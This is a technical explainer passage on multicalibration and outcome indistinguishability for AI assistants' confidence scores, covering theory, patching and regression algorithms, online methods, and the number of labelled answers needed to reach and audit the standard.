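Outcome indistinguishability uses an idea from cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The idea is to judge an object by whether efficient programs can tell it from another. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one by a fixed rule. The long string isn't truly random, but it can replace a random one if no efficient program can tell the difference. Outcome indistinguishability reverses the roles, with a simple random process replacing real outcomes that may follow a complicated fixed law.

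Complexity theorists had a version of multiaccuracy before fairness researchers did. As Dwork and Tankala (2025) explain in *Supersimulators*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009 that any function, however complicated, has a simulator of size O(s/ε²) whose outcomes no test of size s can distinguish from the real ones with an advantage above ε. That simulator is a multiaccurate predictor. This result is called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after a graph theory theorem that any large, dense network splits into a few parts with random-looking connections between them. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves an enhanced lemma that adds a form of calibration, much like the calibrated multiaccuracy described earlier.

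In the 2009 lemma, the simulator is larger than the tests it has to pass. Dwork and Tankala show that it can also be far smaller than the tests, if its size may depend on the function it imitates. They found the idea implicit in the construction for code access, where a test that reads the predictor's code has to be larger than the predictor. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which supersedes their paper, likewise credits their lemma to the original work on outcome indistinguishability. The result is purely theoretical for now. For inputs of length n, a tolerance of 0.1 and tests of size s¹⁰⁰, it guarantees only that the simulator's size s is between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰.

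### What can 80% mean for one answer?

An answer that an assistant has already given is either right or wrong, and repeating it would not change that. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point about forecasts that we can observe how often an event occurs in a group but cannot directly measure the probability of a single event.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which treat probability as a property of groups, and "individualist" ones, which treat it as a property of single cases. He then asks whether group frequencies can supply a probability for an individual. In his example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from the share of his other exams that he fails, or from the share of other students who fail statistics. If these are, say, 10%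 and 40%, each is a reasonable estimate for someone who has only that piece of information. Neither uses all the information, and Dawid finds it far from obvious how to combine them.

This is the reference class problem, and it also applies to an assistant's answers. An answer about a new drug belongs to both medicine and recent events, and the assistant's accuracy may differ between the two. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) makes the general point that when a case lies in two overlapping groups and neither contains the other, there is no conclusive basis for choosing between them.

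Dwork and colleagues avoid the choice by judging a predictor good if no allowed observation can refute it, rather than asking for the true probability. Suppose half of an assistant's citations are real and half are invented, and no efficient program can tell from the text which are which. The true probabilities are then all 1 or 0, but a score of 50% on every citation still passes every efficient test that uses only the text. Dwork and colleagues regard such a score as the best computationally feasible understanding of the outcomes.

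A more direct standard would compare the stated probabilities with the true ones. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction indistinguishability and show that it is too strict. One simple test takes a probability and the real outcome, and outputs 0 with a probability equal to the gap between them. In the ten-answer example, the true probabilities are all 1 or 0 and match the outcomes, so the test never outputs 0 when given them. When given scores of 100% for capitals and 60% for citations, it outputs 0 with probability 0.24, even though those scores match the accuracy in each domain. When the true probabilities are close to 1 or 0, a score can pass only if it is close to them on nearly every answer.

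Dawid also works in the opposite direction, from individual risks to the group frequencies they imply. This leads to essentially unique values, but they are relative to a given body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. Outcome indistinguishability limits the tests, which yields probabilities that a program can compute. These probabilities are not unique, because two scores can pass the same tests and disagree about the same answer.

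Both approaches grew out of work on weather forecasting. Dwork and colleagues note that Dawid proposed calibration as a minimum requirement for forecasts in the early 1980s. Later researchers required calibration on many sets of days at once, such as odd-numbered days or days that follow exactly 40 days of rain. This is close to multicalibration, with sets of days as the groups.

### Passing every test without being right

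*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to the assumption that a fact about a group is relevant to an individual merely because the individual belongs to it. This is subtler than the naive mistake of copying a group's frequency onto each member, which is not the paper's target. Even if 80% of the medical answers an assistant gives with 80% confidence are correct, we still need a reason to treat medicine as the relevant group for a particular answer.

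In the earlier example with medicine and recent events, the flat 70% score passes every test based on the three listed groups. A score that gives each of the four cells its actual accuracy of 50% or 90% also passes them all, although the two scores differ by 20 points on every answer.

Dwork and colleagues accept that a predictor can pass these tests without being true, and write that their results demonstrate the ability to learn a model that is incorrect in ways efficient inspection cannot detect. They also discuss a theorem by Sandroni. He proved that if the true probabilities would almost always pass a forecasting test, whatever the weather, then some forecasting method passes it almost as reliably without knowing those probabilities. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands the weather.

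How much this matters depends on the tests. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that if the class contains every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average absolute difference between the score and the true probabilities. Passing would then require scores close to the true probabilities, which is as unattainable as calibration on every conceivable group. With a smaller class, a developer can focus on the errors that matter most. In their example of a self-driving car, missing a parked vehicle is far worse than missing some leaves. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one where both are about 0.1. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) goes further by building the tests from the losses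 that decision-makers would suffer.

Disagreement between two scores can also supply a new test. The flat 70% score is higher than its rival on half the questions, where real accuracy is 50%. Suppose a test outputs 1 when the rival score is lower and the answer is correct. It does so with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on outcomes simulated from the flat score, so the flat score fails for any ε below 0.10. Whenever two scores differ widely on many answers, real accuracy cannot match both, and enough labelled answers will show that at least one of them is wrong. Objectors are still right that this does not settle which probability is true for a single answer.

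New information can also show that a score is wrong. If the assistant gains access to a database of published papers, a test can look up each citation and refute the 50% score, which no test could do from the text alone. Dwork and colleagues propose starting again from the old predictor, with the new information and the stronger tests. They show that this cannot go on indefinitely, because every substantial correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities.

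## How is a confidence score made multicalibrated?

Developers usually post-process an assistant's existing confidence score. They compare the score with a calibration set of answers that people have marked right or wrong, then correct it without retraining the assistant.

Marginal calibration takes only one pass. The developer sorts the answers into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of answers in its bin that were correct, which Detommaso and colleagues call histogram binning. One pass also works for groups that don't overlap, since the developer can treat each group separately. Overlapping groups need more than one pass, because correcting the scores on medical questions also changes the scores in every other group that contains some of those questions.

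### Patching one group and level at a time

The standard algorithm goes back to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Round every score to the nearest level on a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each combination of a listed group and a level, compute the bias, which is the share of correct answers minus the score. Square it and multiply by the combination's mass, its share of all cases.
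3. Take the combination with the largest product, move its score to the observed share of correct answers, and round again. This is one patch.
4. Repeat until, in every group, the average squared error times the group's mass is at most a tolerance α.

Without the rounding, each patch could create a new confidence level, and eventually most levels would have too few labelled answers for a useful estimate.

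### A run by hand

Suppose the list contains group A (questions about law), group B (questions that need a calculation) and the group of all questions. A and B divide the questions into four cells of equal size, and the assistant gives every answer 70% confidence. Accuracy is 40% on questions in both A and B, 80% on those only in A, 90% on those only in B and 70% on those in neither. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the score is marginally calibrated.

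Overall accuracy is 60% in A and 65% in B. The product of mass and squared bias is therefore 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005 for A and 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125 for B, so the algorithm patches A first. The table shows the scores after each patch.

| Patch | Both (40% correct) | A only (80%) | B only (90%) | Neither (70%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| A at 70%, moved to 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.205 |
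| B at 60%, moved to 40% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.195 |
| B at 70%, moved to 90% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 0.185 |
| A at 60%, moved to 80% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 0.175 |

The first patch makes A correct on average but creates larger errors in B. Group B used to have one confidence level, with a bias of 5 points. It now has two, 60% and 70%, and each is off by 20 points. The overall average also gets worse, since mean confidence drops to 65% while accuracy stays at 70%.

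The algorithm can use these new errors, though, to find its next patch. "B at 60%" contains exactly the questions that belong to both groups, a combination nobody had listed. Patching it lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.01, and the remaining two patches lower it by 0.01 each. The score started 0.035 above the 0.175 that the true cell accuracies would give, and the four patches together remove that excess.

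Patching doesn't always find such combinations. In the earlier example with medicine and recent events, the flat 70% score was already multicalibrated on the listed groups, so the algorithm would stop without making a patch.

The finished score consists of the original score and the list of patches, applied in order. For a new question that belongs only to A, the score starts at 70%, drops to 60% with the first patch, is unchanged by the two patches for B, and rises to 80% with the last patch. The order matters because it affects which patches apply. If the last patch came directly after the first, the score for a question in both groups would go from 70% to 60% to 80%, and the patch for "B at 60%" would no longer apply.

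### Why the process has to stop

Since one patch can undo part of another, it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever finishes. The proof uses the Brier score to measure progress. Let S be the patched combination, μ its mass and Δ its bias, the average of y − f(x) over the cases in S. Adding Δ to every score in S changes the average squared error there to

E[(y − f − Δ)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2Δ · E[y − f] + Δ² = E[(y − f)²] − Δ²

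The last step holds because E[y − f] is Δ. Nothing changes outside S, so the Brier score over all cases falls by exactly μΔ², the quantity the algorithm maximises when it chooses a patch. Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* gives this calculation for a single correction to all cases at once. The calculation doesn't require the cases in S to share one score, which matters for the larger bins below.

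The algorithm must stop, because each round lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount and the score can't fall below zero. While the algorithm is running, the products of mass and squared bias in some group add up to more than α. If the grid divides the range from 0 to 1 into about 1/α steps, the largest of these products is at least α²/2, for any α up to one half. Patching the score there lowers the Brier score by that product. Rounding the patched score then moves it by at most α/2, which raises the Brier score by at most α²/4. Each round therefore lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4, and Detommaso and colleagues state a bound of fewer than 4/α² rounds.

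This bound is very cautious. With α = 0.001 it allows almost four million rounds, while the run above would take four.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a score of 50% for every case and use a different tolerance, so their bound looks different. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, ten confidence levels and groups that each hold at least 5% of the cases, the constants in their proof give a limit of 3.2 million patches. A simpler version that patches whole groups, which is enough for multiaccuracy, needs at most about 10,700. The first limit is larger because a single confidence level within a small group can contain very few cases, and correcting it makes very little progress.

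### What happens to accuracy

The same calculation shows that multicalibration need not make a score less accurate. Apart from rounding, every patch lowers the squared error. The first rounding can raise it, but Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, bounds the increase at 2δ for levels that are δ apart, which is 0.02 for levels one percentage point apart. If the score was already calibrated, rounding to the nearest level raises the squared error by at most (δ/2)², or 0.000025 for the same spacing.

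Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more general result for any existing score h. They add h's own confidence levels to the list of groups, so that one group is "everything h scores around 80%". The multicalibrated score's squared error then exceeds h's by at most 6α. If the new score differs a lot from h, its squared error must be lower. For a grid of width λ, the error falls by at least the average squared change minus (4α + λ). With α = λ = 0.01, for example, if the average squared change is 0.09 (about 30 points per answer), the error falls by at least 0.04.

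The result also applies to several scores at once. A developer could list the confidence levels from the assistant's own statements, the model's word probabilities and a separate rating program. The resulting score would be about as accurate as the best of the three, even if the developer didn't know in advance which was best.

The bound of 6α on the rise in Brier score is strong only when α is small. At a tolerance of five percentage points, it allows a rise of 0.30, which is more than the Brier score of 0.25 from assigning 50% confidence to every answer. In practice, the steady fall in the Brier score during patching is more reassuring than this worst-case bound.

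The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases, so a patch can make the score worse for some of them. In the hand-worked run, the score for questions in A only was 10 points too low at the start, 20 points too low after the first patch, and not correct until the fourth. A developer who stopped after one patch would have improved the overall Brier score but given users who ask those questions a less accurate score.

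### Overfitting

So far the argument has treated the observed shares of correct answers as exact. A developer has only a calibration set, so each bias is an estimate. Suppose the true bias of a combination with mass μ is b, and the estimate is d. After a patch of size d, the remaining bias is b − d, so the Brier score on new answers changes by

μ × [(b − d)² − b²]

The patch helps only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the bias being corrected, but it always appears to help on the calibration set.

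Choosing the largest apparent bias makes this worse. Suppose a score of 80% is exactly right in each of 200 separate combinations, each with 50 labelled answers. The observed share of correct answers would typically miss 80% by around 6 points by chance. The largest of the 200 gaps would be about 17 points, and the algorithm would patch it first. If it patched all 200, the Brier score would on average appear to fall by 0.0032 on the calibration set but rise by 0.0032 on new answers.

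Statisticians have a standard way to allow for many comparisons, provided that the list of comparisons is fixed before anyone looks at the data. For a single correction to the overall mean, Roth shows that the remaining error on new cases is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of labelled answers. For 1,000 answers and a probability of 95%, this is 8.6 points. With many fixed groups, the developer makes the permitted failure probability for each one smaller, which raises the limit only slowly.

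This works for multiaccuracy, where the sets to check are just the listed groups. It does not work directly for multicalibration, because the sets depend on the current scores, which depend on earlier results from the same data. In the hand-worked run, the set "B at 60%" existed only because A's accuracy on the labelled answers was 60%. A developer could draw fresh labelled answers for every patch, but that would be very expensive.

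### Limiting what the data reveal

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample, with differential privacy limiting how much the algorithm learns from it. Researchers developed this technique to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of each possible output. Here the records are labelled cases. If no single case has much influence on the patches, the patches can't depend heavily on the sample's peculiarities, so their accuracy carries over to new cases.

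To achieve this, they put a procedure called a guess-and-check oracle between the algorithm and the data. For each combination of group and level, the algorithm submits its current mean confidence as a guess. With a tolerance of 10 points, the oracle behaves as follows:

- If the guess is within 5 points of the right value, the oracle returns only a tick.
- If the guess is more than 10 points off, the oracle returns a number that is accurate to within 2.5 points.
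- In between, it may do either.

A tick reveals little about the data, so the algorithm can receive many of them. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the total number of guesses. Numerical answers reveal more, but each one leads to a patch, and the progress proof limits the number of patches. That proof therefore shows that the algorithm stops and also limits how much it can learn about its sample.

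### Larger bins, linear corrections and early stopping

Detommaso and colleagues found that plain patching overfits on language-model data, and they make three practical changes.

The first is to use larger sets. The algorithm can patch all the answers in a group with 70% confidence or less, or all those with 70% or more, instead of only those at exactly 70%. If the bias is zero for every "or less" set, it is also zero at each level. For example, if the errors add up to zero both for the answers at 70% or less and for those at 60% or less, they must also add up to zero for the answers at exactly 70%. The larger sets make the estimates more reliable. If a group has 1,000 labelled answers spread evenly over ten levels, each level contains 100, but at every level at least one of the two larger sets contains 600 or more.

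This equivalence is exact only when the bias is zero. Suppose the errors in each "or less" set can add up to 1% of the number of answers in the group. The errors at a single level, which is the difference between two such sets, can then add up to 2%. If that level holds 10% of the group's answers, confidence there could still be 20 points off. Using the larger sets reduces overfitting but makes the check on individual levels looser.

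The second change is to replace the constant shift with a linear correction. A larger set contains answers with different scores, and moving them all by the same amount may not suit them. Detommaso and colleagues instead fit

new score = expit(a + b · logit(old score))

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and expit reverses it, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. They choose a and b to minimise the squared error in the patched set. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes about 55%, which suits an assistant that is more overconfident the surer it claims to be.

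They argue that the progress proof still applies because the best linear correction is at least as good as the best constant shift. This is true when the correction is linear on the probability scale. However, they run the logit version, which can't reproduce every constant shift in probability when the scores in a set differ, so the argument applies only approximately and doesn't prove progress for their method.

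The third change is early stopping. The developer sets aside part of the labelled answers as a validation set, and the algorithm stops when a patch no longer lowers the squared error there. In theory, every patch lowers the error on the answers used to compute it, so a patch that does not lower the error on the validation set is probably fitting noise. The algorithm also stops when the set chosen for patching contains too small a share of the answers.

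Detommaso and colleagues tested the first two changes separately. The larger bins produced most of the improvement, while linear corrections on the original small bins did worse than plain patching on five of six datasets.

### Multiaccuracy by regression

If multiaccuracy is enough, one regression can replace the patches. Detommaso and colleagues describe the method, which they credit to *Low-Degree Multicalibration*. The developer adds a correction λ for each group that a question belongs to:

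new score = f(x) + Σ λ_g · g(x)

Here g(x) is 1 if the case is in group g and 0 otherwise, and the developer chooses all the corrections together to minimise the squared error. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each λ_g must be zero. That derivative is

2 · E[g(x) · (new score − y)]

so the errors in every group average to zero, which is the definition of multiaccuracy. Overlap causes no difficulty because the regression fits all the groups at once.

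In the hand-worked example, the regression gives a correction of +15 points for all questions, −20 for A and −10 for B. The results are easy to check against the true accuracies:

| Cell | Accuracy | Score after regression | Score after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| A only | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| B only | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Neither | 70% | 85% | 70% |

Mean confidence now matches accuracy in A (60%), in B (65%) and overall (70%). But every cell is 15 points off, including the questions in neither group, whose score was right before. The Brier score falls by 0.0125, compared with 0.035 for patching. The regression can only add a fixed amount for each group, so it can't make a separate correction for questions in both, where the assistant does badly. Adding "both A and B" to the list of groups fixes this and gives the same scores as patching.

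A sum of corrections can also push a score below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by adding the corrections to the logit of the score and minimising the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The derivative of this loss with respect to a group's correction is again the average error in that group, so the result is still multiaccurate.

Regression is less prone to overfitting than plain patching because it estimates one number per group and keeps the groups fixed. A developer with few labelled answers and a carefully chosen list of groups may therefore prefer regression, despite its weaker guarantee.

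### Correcting scores as questions arrive

The methods so far start from a calibration set collected in advance, whereas online methods keep correcting the score as new questions arrive. *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) uses a setting in which, each round, a question arrives, the algorithm assigns a confidence, and it then receives feedback on whether the answer was correct. The goal is for the confidences to be multicalibrated over many rounds, without any assumption about where the questions come from. Researchers therefore imagine an adversary who chooses both questions and outcomes to make the algorithm perform as badly as possible.

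An algorithm that follows a fixed rule can't succeed against such an adversary. The adversary makes the answer wrong whenever the rule gives 50% or more, and right otherwise, so every confidence level is off by at least 50 points. The algorithm has to choose its score partly at random, so that the adversary can know the probability of each score but not which one will be drawn.

*Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) treats each round as a zero-sum game in which the algorithm tries to keep a measure of total miscalibration from growing and the adversary tries to increase it. If the adversary had to reveal the true probability of a correct answer first, the algorithm could state the nearest score on its grid, and the measure would hardly grow. By the minimax theorem, the algorithm can do just as well without learning that probability, provided it randomises its score in the right way. The paper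 also shows that it never needs to randomise between more than two scores in a round.

A simplified version of the algorithm keeps a running total of the outcomes minus the scores for every group and confidence level. A positive total means that the assistant has been right more often than stated. When a question arrives, the algorithm adds up the totals at each level over the groups that contain the question. If the sum is +3 at 70% and −1 at 80%, the algorithm states 70% with probability ¼ and 80% with probability ¾, so that the weighted sums cancel: ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0.

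To measure progress, take the squares of all the running totals and add them up. In each round, this sum changes by at most 1 for each group that contains the question, plus twice the sum at the chosen level times (y − score). The expected value of the second part is

2 × [¼ × 3 × (y − 0.7) − ¾ × 1 × (y − 0.8)] = 0.15

The outcome y no longer appears, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. On a finer grid with levels one point apart, the result would be 0.015. If all the sums are positive, the algorithm states 100%, and if all are negative, it states 0%. With 10 groups, 100,000 questions and a sufficiently fine grid, a running total would be at most about 1,000 on average, or 1% of the number of questions.

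*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) generalises this argument to problems with many objectives at once and gives an almost optimal rule for multicalibration that avoids solving a linear program in every round. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) extends the online method from averages to other properties of the outcomes.

Online methods suit an assistant only where outcomes become known, for example when a program tests code the assistant has written. Most users never report whether an answer was right. A developer can also run an online algorithm over an ordinary calibration set, as *Online Multivalid Learning* describes, but the resulting score is random too, so the same answer could get 70% confidence on one occasion and 80% on another.

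## How many labelled answers does it take to reach the standard and to check it?

To label an assistant's answer, someone has to find out whether it was correct. There are two ways to estimate how many labels multicalibration takes, and they give very different figures. Theorists prove how the number grows, in the worst case, as the permitted error shrinks. A developer can instead count the combinations of domain and confidence level and decide how precisely to measure each one.

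### The worst case

The multicalibration error defined earlier is the largest value, over all listed groups, of a group's ECE times its mass. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that about ε⁻³ labelled answers are enough to bring this error down to ε, and that no method can do this with substantially fewer in the worst case. "About" leaves out factors that grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The result assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the cases the score will be used on, and that the method must succeed at least two-thirds of the time. The number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, up to some fixed power of 1/ε.

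Marginal calibration needs only about ε⁻² labels. A developer can reach it by estimating the assistant's overall accuracy and giving every answer that number as its confidence. An average estimated from n labels is typically off by something like 1/√n, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Without constants and logarithms, the two compare as follows:

| Target error ε | Marginal calibration, ε⁻² | Multicalibration, ε⁻³ |
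|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

These are worst-case growth rates, so they are unsuitable for deciding how many labels to collect. They also omit factors that matter a lot at realistic accuracies. The exact lower bound divides ε⁻³ by the cube of ln(1/ε), which is about 98 at ε = 0.01. At that accuracy, the proof rules out only methods that use fewer than some constant times 10,000 labels, not a constant times a million.

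### From the seventh power to the third

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original 2018 algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to α⁻⁵·⁵ × γ⁻¹·⁵, where α is the tolerance and γ the minimum group mass. To compare it with later work, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* sets both equal to ε, since a group with mass below ε can't add more than ε to the error. This gives ε⁻⁷, or 10¹⁴ labels at ε = 0.01.

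*Online Multivalid Learning* reduced the exponent to 4. Its guarantee limits the error at each confidence level separately. With about 1/ε levels, the weighted error at each level must stay below ε² to keep the total below ε, and measuring an average to within ε² takes about ε⁻⁴ labels.

Allowing each of K levels a noise of 1/√T, where T is the number of labelled answers, gives a total of K/√T. This is wasteful because the levels share the answers, and a level with few answers adds little noise to the total. A 2025 online algorithm by Noarov and co-authors takes advantage of this to reduce the total to about √(K/T). For a million answers and 100 levels, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Rounding scores to the nearest of K levels adds an error of at most 1/(2K), here 0.005. More levels reduce the rounding error but increase the noise, and the best compromise is for K to grow as the cube root of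 T. Both errors then shrink as the cube root of 1/T, so reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻³ labels.

To get a finished score from this online algorithm, a developer runs it through the labelled answers one at a time and averages the rules from all the rounds, which gives a randomised score. It is an open question whether ε⁻³ labels are also enough for a score without randomness. A developer could make the random choices once and then fix them, but if a single question makes up a large share of the traffic, one unlucky draw would affect all the answers to it.

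The published bounds did not fall steadily. For an average absolute error of ε, Gopalan and colleagues' 2022 algorithm for full multicalibration needs ε⁻⁸ labels, and a 2023 boosting method needs ε⁻¹⁰. Much of this increase comes from converting between error measures. The boosting method needs α⁻⁵ labels to reduce the average squared error to α, and guaranteeing an average absolute error of ε that way requires α = ε². The new bound's exponent also depends on the measure. It is 3 for absolute error and 3/2 for squared error, so an absolute error of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.0001 both correspond to a million labels.

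### Why fewer labels can't always be enough

Until 2025, the only known lower bound was the ε⁻² needed to estimate an average. Gibbs and Tibshirani then raised it to ε⁻²·⁵, but only for scores without randomness. The ε⁻³ bound also covers randomised scores. Its proof constructs a case where so much about the assistant's accuracy can be inferred from a multicalibrated score that learning the score must require a large sample.

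The construction starts with m equally common kinds of question, ordered from least to most accurately answered, with m roughly equal to 1/ε. The assistant's accuracy on the odd-numbered kinds is known and rises in equal steps. Its accuracy on each even-numbered kind is either the same as on the kind before it or very slightly higher. The developer knows this design but not which of these slight rises are present. With 64 kinds, for example, the known accuracies could start at 25% and rise by 0.39 percentage points at a time, and each of the 32 hidden rises would be either zero or 0.1 points. The proof uses only some of the possible patterns of hidden rises, chosen so that any two differ in at least an eighth of the rises, but there are still exponentially many.

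The next step is to list groups that stop errors from cancelling. The kinds are ordered from least to most accurate, so among answers with the same confidence v, v is too high for kinds before some cut-off and too low for those after it. If we keep the sign of the errors before the cut-off and reverse it after, every error becomes positive and none cancel. Multicalibration limits the total error in each listed group, so it also limits the total absolute error if a weighted combination of the groups comes close to this pattern of signs.

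A separate group for every cut-off would do this, but the proof uses far fewer. It divides the ordered kinds into blocks of one, then separately into blocks of two, four and so on. The kinds before any cut-off make up at most one block of each size. The first 11 kinds, for example, are a block of eight, a block of two and a single kind. Each block gets its own string of plus and minus signs, almost uncorrelated with the strings of other blocks of the same size. For each block size, every position in the strings defines two groups, the kinds whose block has a plus there and the kinds whose block has a minus. Adding and subtracting these groups according to one block's string approximately picks out that block. The number of groups grows only with the fourth power of the logarithm of m.

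With these groups, a score's average distance from the true accuracies is at most its multicalibration error times a logarithmic factor. If that distance is small enough compared with the hidden rises, the score is closer to the true staircase than to any other allowed staircase. Anyone who has the score can then work out all the hidden rises.

The last step counts the labels needed to learn that much. Detecting a difference in accuracy of about 1/m takes about m² labels, and this must be done for each of about m kinds, so the total is about m³, or roughly ε⁻³. The formal version uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many possibilities from limited information. Identifying the staircase takes information proportional to m, and each label supplies at most about 1/m², so this also gives about m³ labels.

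An assistant's real accuracy is unlikely to follow such a staircase, and a developer is unlikely to choose groups that fit it so exactly. For most lists of groups, a much coarser score may already be multicalibrated.

### Few groups, simple tests and harder targets

The ε⁻³ lower bound holds only if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, although slow growth is enough. If the number of groups is fixed at k, they divide the questions into at most 2ᵏ cells. A developer can then estimate the assistant's accuracy in each cell and use that estimate as the confidence there, which takes about 2ᵏ × ε⁻² labels.

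At ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, this method would need 80,000 labels for three overlapping groups and 640,000 for six. Seven would need 1.28 million, more than the million from the general bound. Domains that don't overlap need far fewer labels, since 50 of them form only 50 cells. The drawback of this method is that every answer in a cell gets the same confidence.

No one has yet determined exactly how the number of labels needed depends on ε and the number of groups together. The best upper bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of groups raises the bound only slightly.

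For outcome indistinguishability with tests that have no access to the predictor, Dwork and colleagues' bound on the number of labelled answers is of order ε⁻⁴ times the logarithm of the number of tests. Hu and colleagues replace that logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension of the tests, roughly the largest number of cases on which they can produce every pattern of high and low outputs. A finite number of labelled answers can therefore be enough even for infinitely many tests, if the tests are simple enough. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if a developer already knows that an assistant gets every question of some kind wrong, tests restricted to those questions need no labels.

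A predictor needs more labels when it has to state more than one property of an outcome. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied lists of properties in which each one is defined relative to those before it. In their example, a hospital predicts a patient's expected length of stay, the variance around it and the skewness caused by occasional very long stays. For k such properties, with k at least 2, about ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ labels are necessary and sufficient under some regularity conditions, so the hospital's three properties need about ε⁻⁵. Answers that are simply right or wrong don't need these extra labels, because the probability of being right determines the variance and every other property.

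### A budget for fifty domains

Suppose a developer has 50 domains that don't overlap and a score with ten confidence levels, which makes 500 cells. With 100 labels in each, she needs 50,000 labels. If the true accuracy in a cell is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The measured figure will be within about 8 points of the truth 95% of the time. If checking an answer takes three minutes, the whole job takes 2,500 hours.

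Halving the standard error quadruples the number of labels needed. A standard error of 2 points would take 400 labels per cell, or 200,000 in total, and a standard error of 1 point would take 800,000 in total. A developer who wants only multiaccuracy can pool the ten levels in each domain, so 100 labels per domain, or 5,000 in total, give the same 4-point standard error for each domain's average.

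Overlap between groups can lower or raise the number of labels needed. One labelled answer counts towards every group it belongs to, so if each answer belonged to two of the 50 domains, about 25,000 labels could fill the 500 cells. But the developer may also want to add combinations such as "recent medical questions". Splitting every domain into recent and older questions doubles the number of cells and labels needed.

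This budget grows in proportion to the number of domains, whereas the theoretical bounds grow only with its logarithm, because the two use different measures of error. The theoretical error is multiplied by the group's mass, so at ε = 0.01 a domain with 2% of the questions can be 50 points off and still meet the standard. The 50,000 labels give the same precision in every domain, however rare it is.

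### Domains that users rarely ask about

A domain with 1% of the traffic needs 1,000 labels in this budget, 100 for each of its ten levels. If the developer labels a random sample of all answers, she has to label about 100,000 to get them. She needs even more if the assistant uses some levels rarely. A level with 2% of the domain's answers would get only about 20 of the 1,000 labels, and bringing it up to 100 would take about 500,000 random labels.

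Sampling by domain avoids this. The developer sorts the questions by domain before labelling any, which is possible because the rule that defines a group uses only information available when the assistant answers. She may have to sort 100,000 questions to find 1,000 from the rare domain, but she labels only those 1,000. The confidence scores are also known before anyone checks an answer, so she can choose exactly 100 answers from each confidence level.

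The price is less precision elsewhere. Suppose one domain has 51% of the traffic and 49 others have 1% each, accuracy is 80% everywhere and the assistant uses its ten levels equally often. With 50,000 labels, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Random sample | 1,000 from each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the large domain | 25,500 | 1,000 |
| Labels in each small domain | 500 | 1,000 |
| Standard error per level, large domain | 0.8 points | 4 points |
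| Standard error per level, small domain | 5.7 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of overall accuracy | 0.18 points | 0.65 points |

Any average over several domains now has to weight each domain by its real share of the traffic. If accuracy were 90% in the large domain and 70% in the others, overall accuracy would be 80.2%, but the unweighted average of the 50,000 labels would be 70.4%. The patching algorithm needs the same weights when groups overlap, because otherwise it would correct the scores for a different mix of questions from the one users ask.

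### Measuring the error of a finished score

A developer can't check a corrected score with the same labels she used to correct it, because the correction partly fits the noise in those labels. She needs a second set, and if she wants the same precision, the total doubles to 100,000 labels.

The obvious measure is the largest group-wise ECE. It is in percentage points, so users can understand it, but chance alone makes it positive. If a score is perfectly calibrated and the standard error in every cell is 4 points, the measured gaps will average about 3.2 points, because a gap in either direction counts as positive. The largest ECE among 50 such domains will be about 5 points. With only ten labels per cell, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 12.6 points and the measured ECE is about 10. A small domain can therefore easily look like the worst one even if its scores are well calibrated.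 *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier experiments in which small groups often determined the worst-group error.

An evaluator can check how much of a measured error is due to chance by simulating outcomes from the stated confidences, as in the definition of outcome indistinguishability. She keeps the questions and confidences fixed, draws new right-or-wrong outcomes many times, and computes the largest group-wise ECE each time. If the measured value is no larger than most of the simulated ones, she has no evidence of miscalibration.

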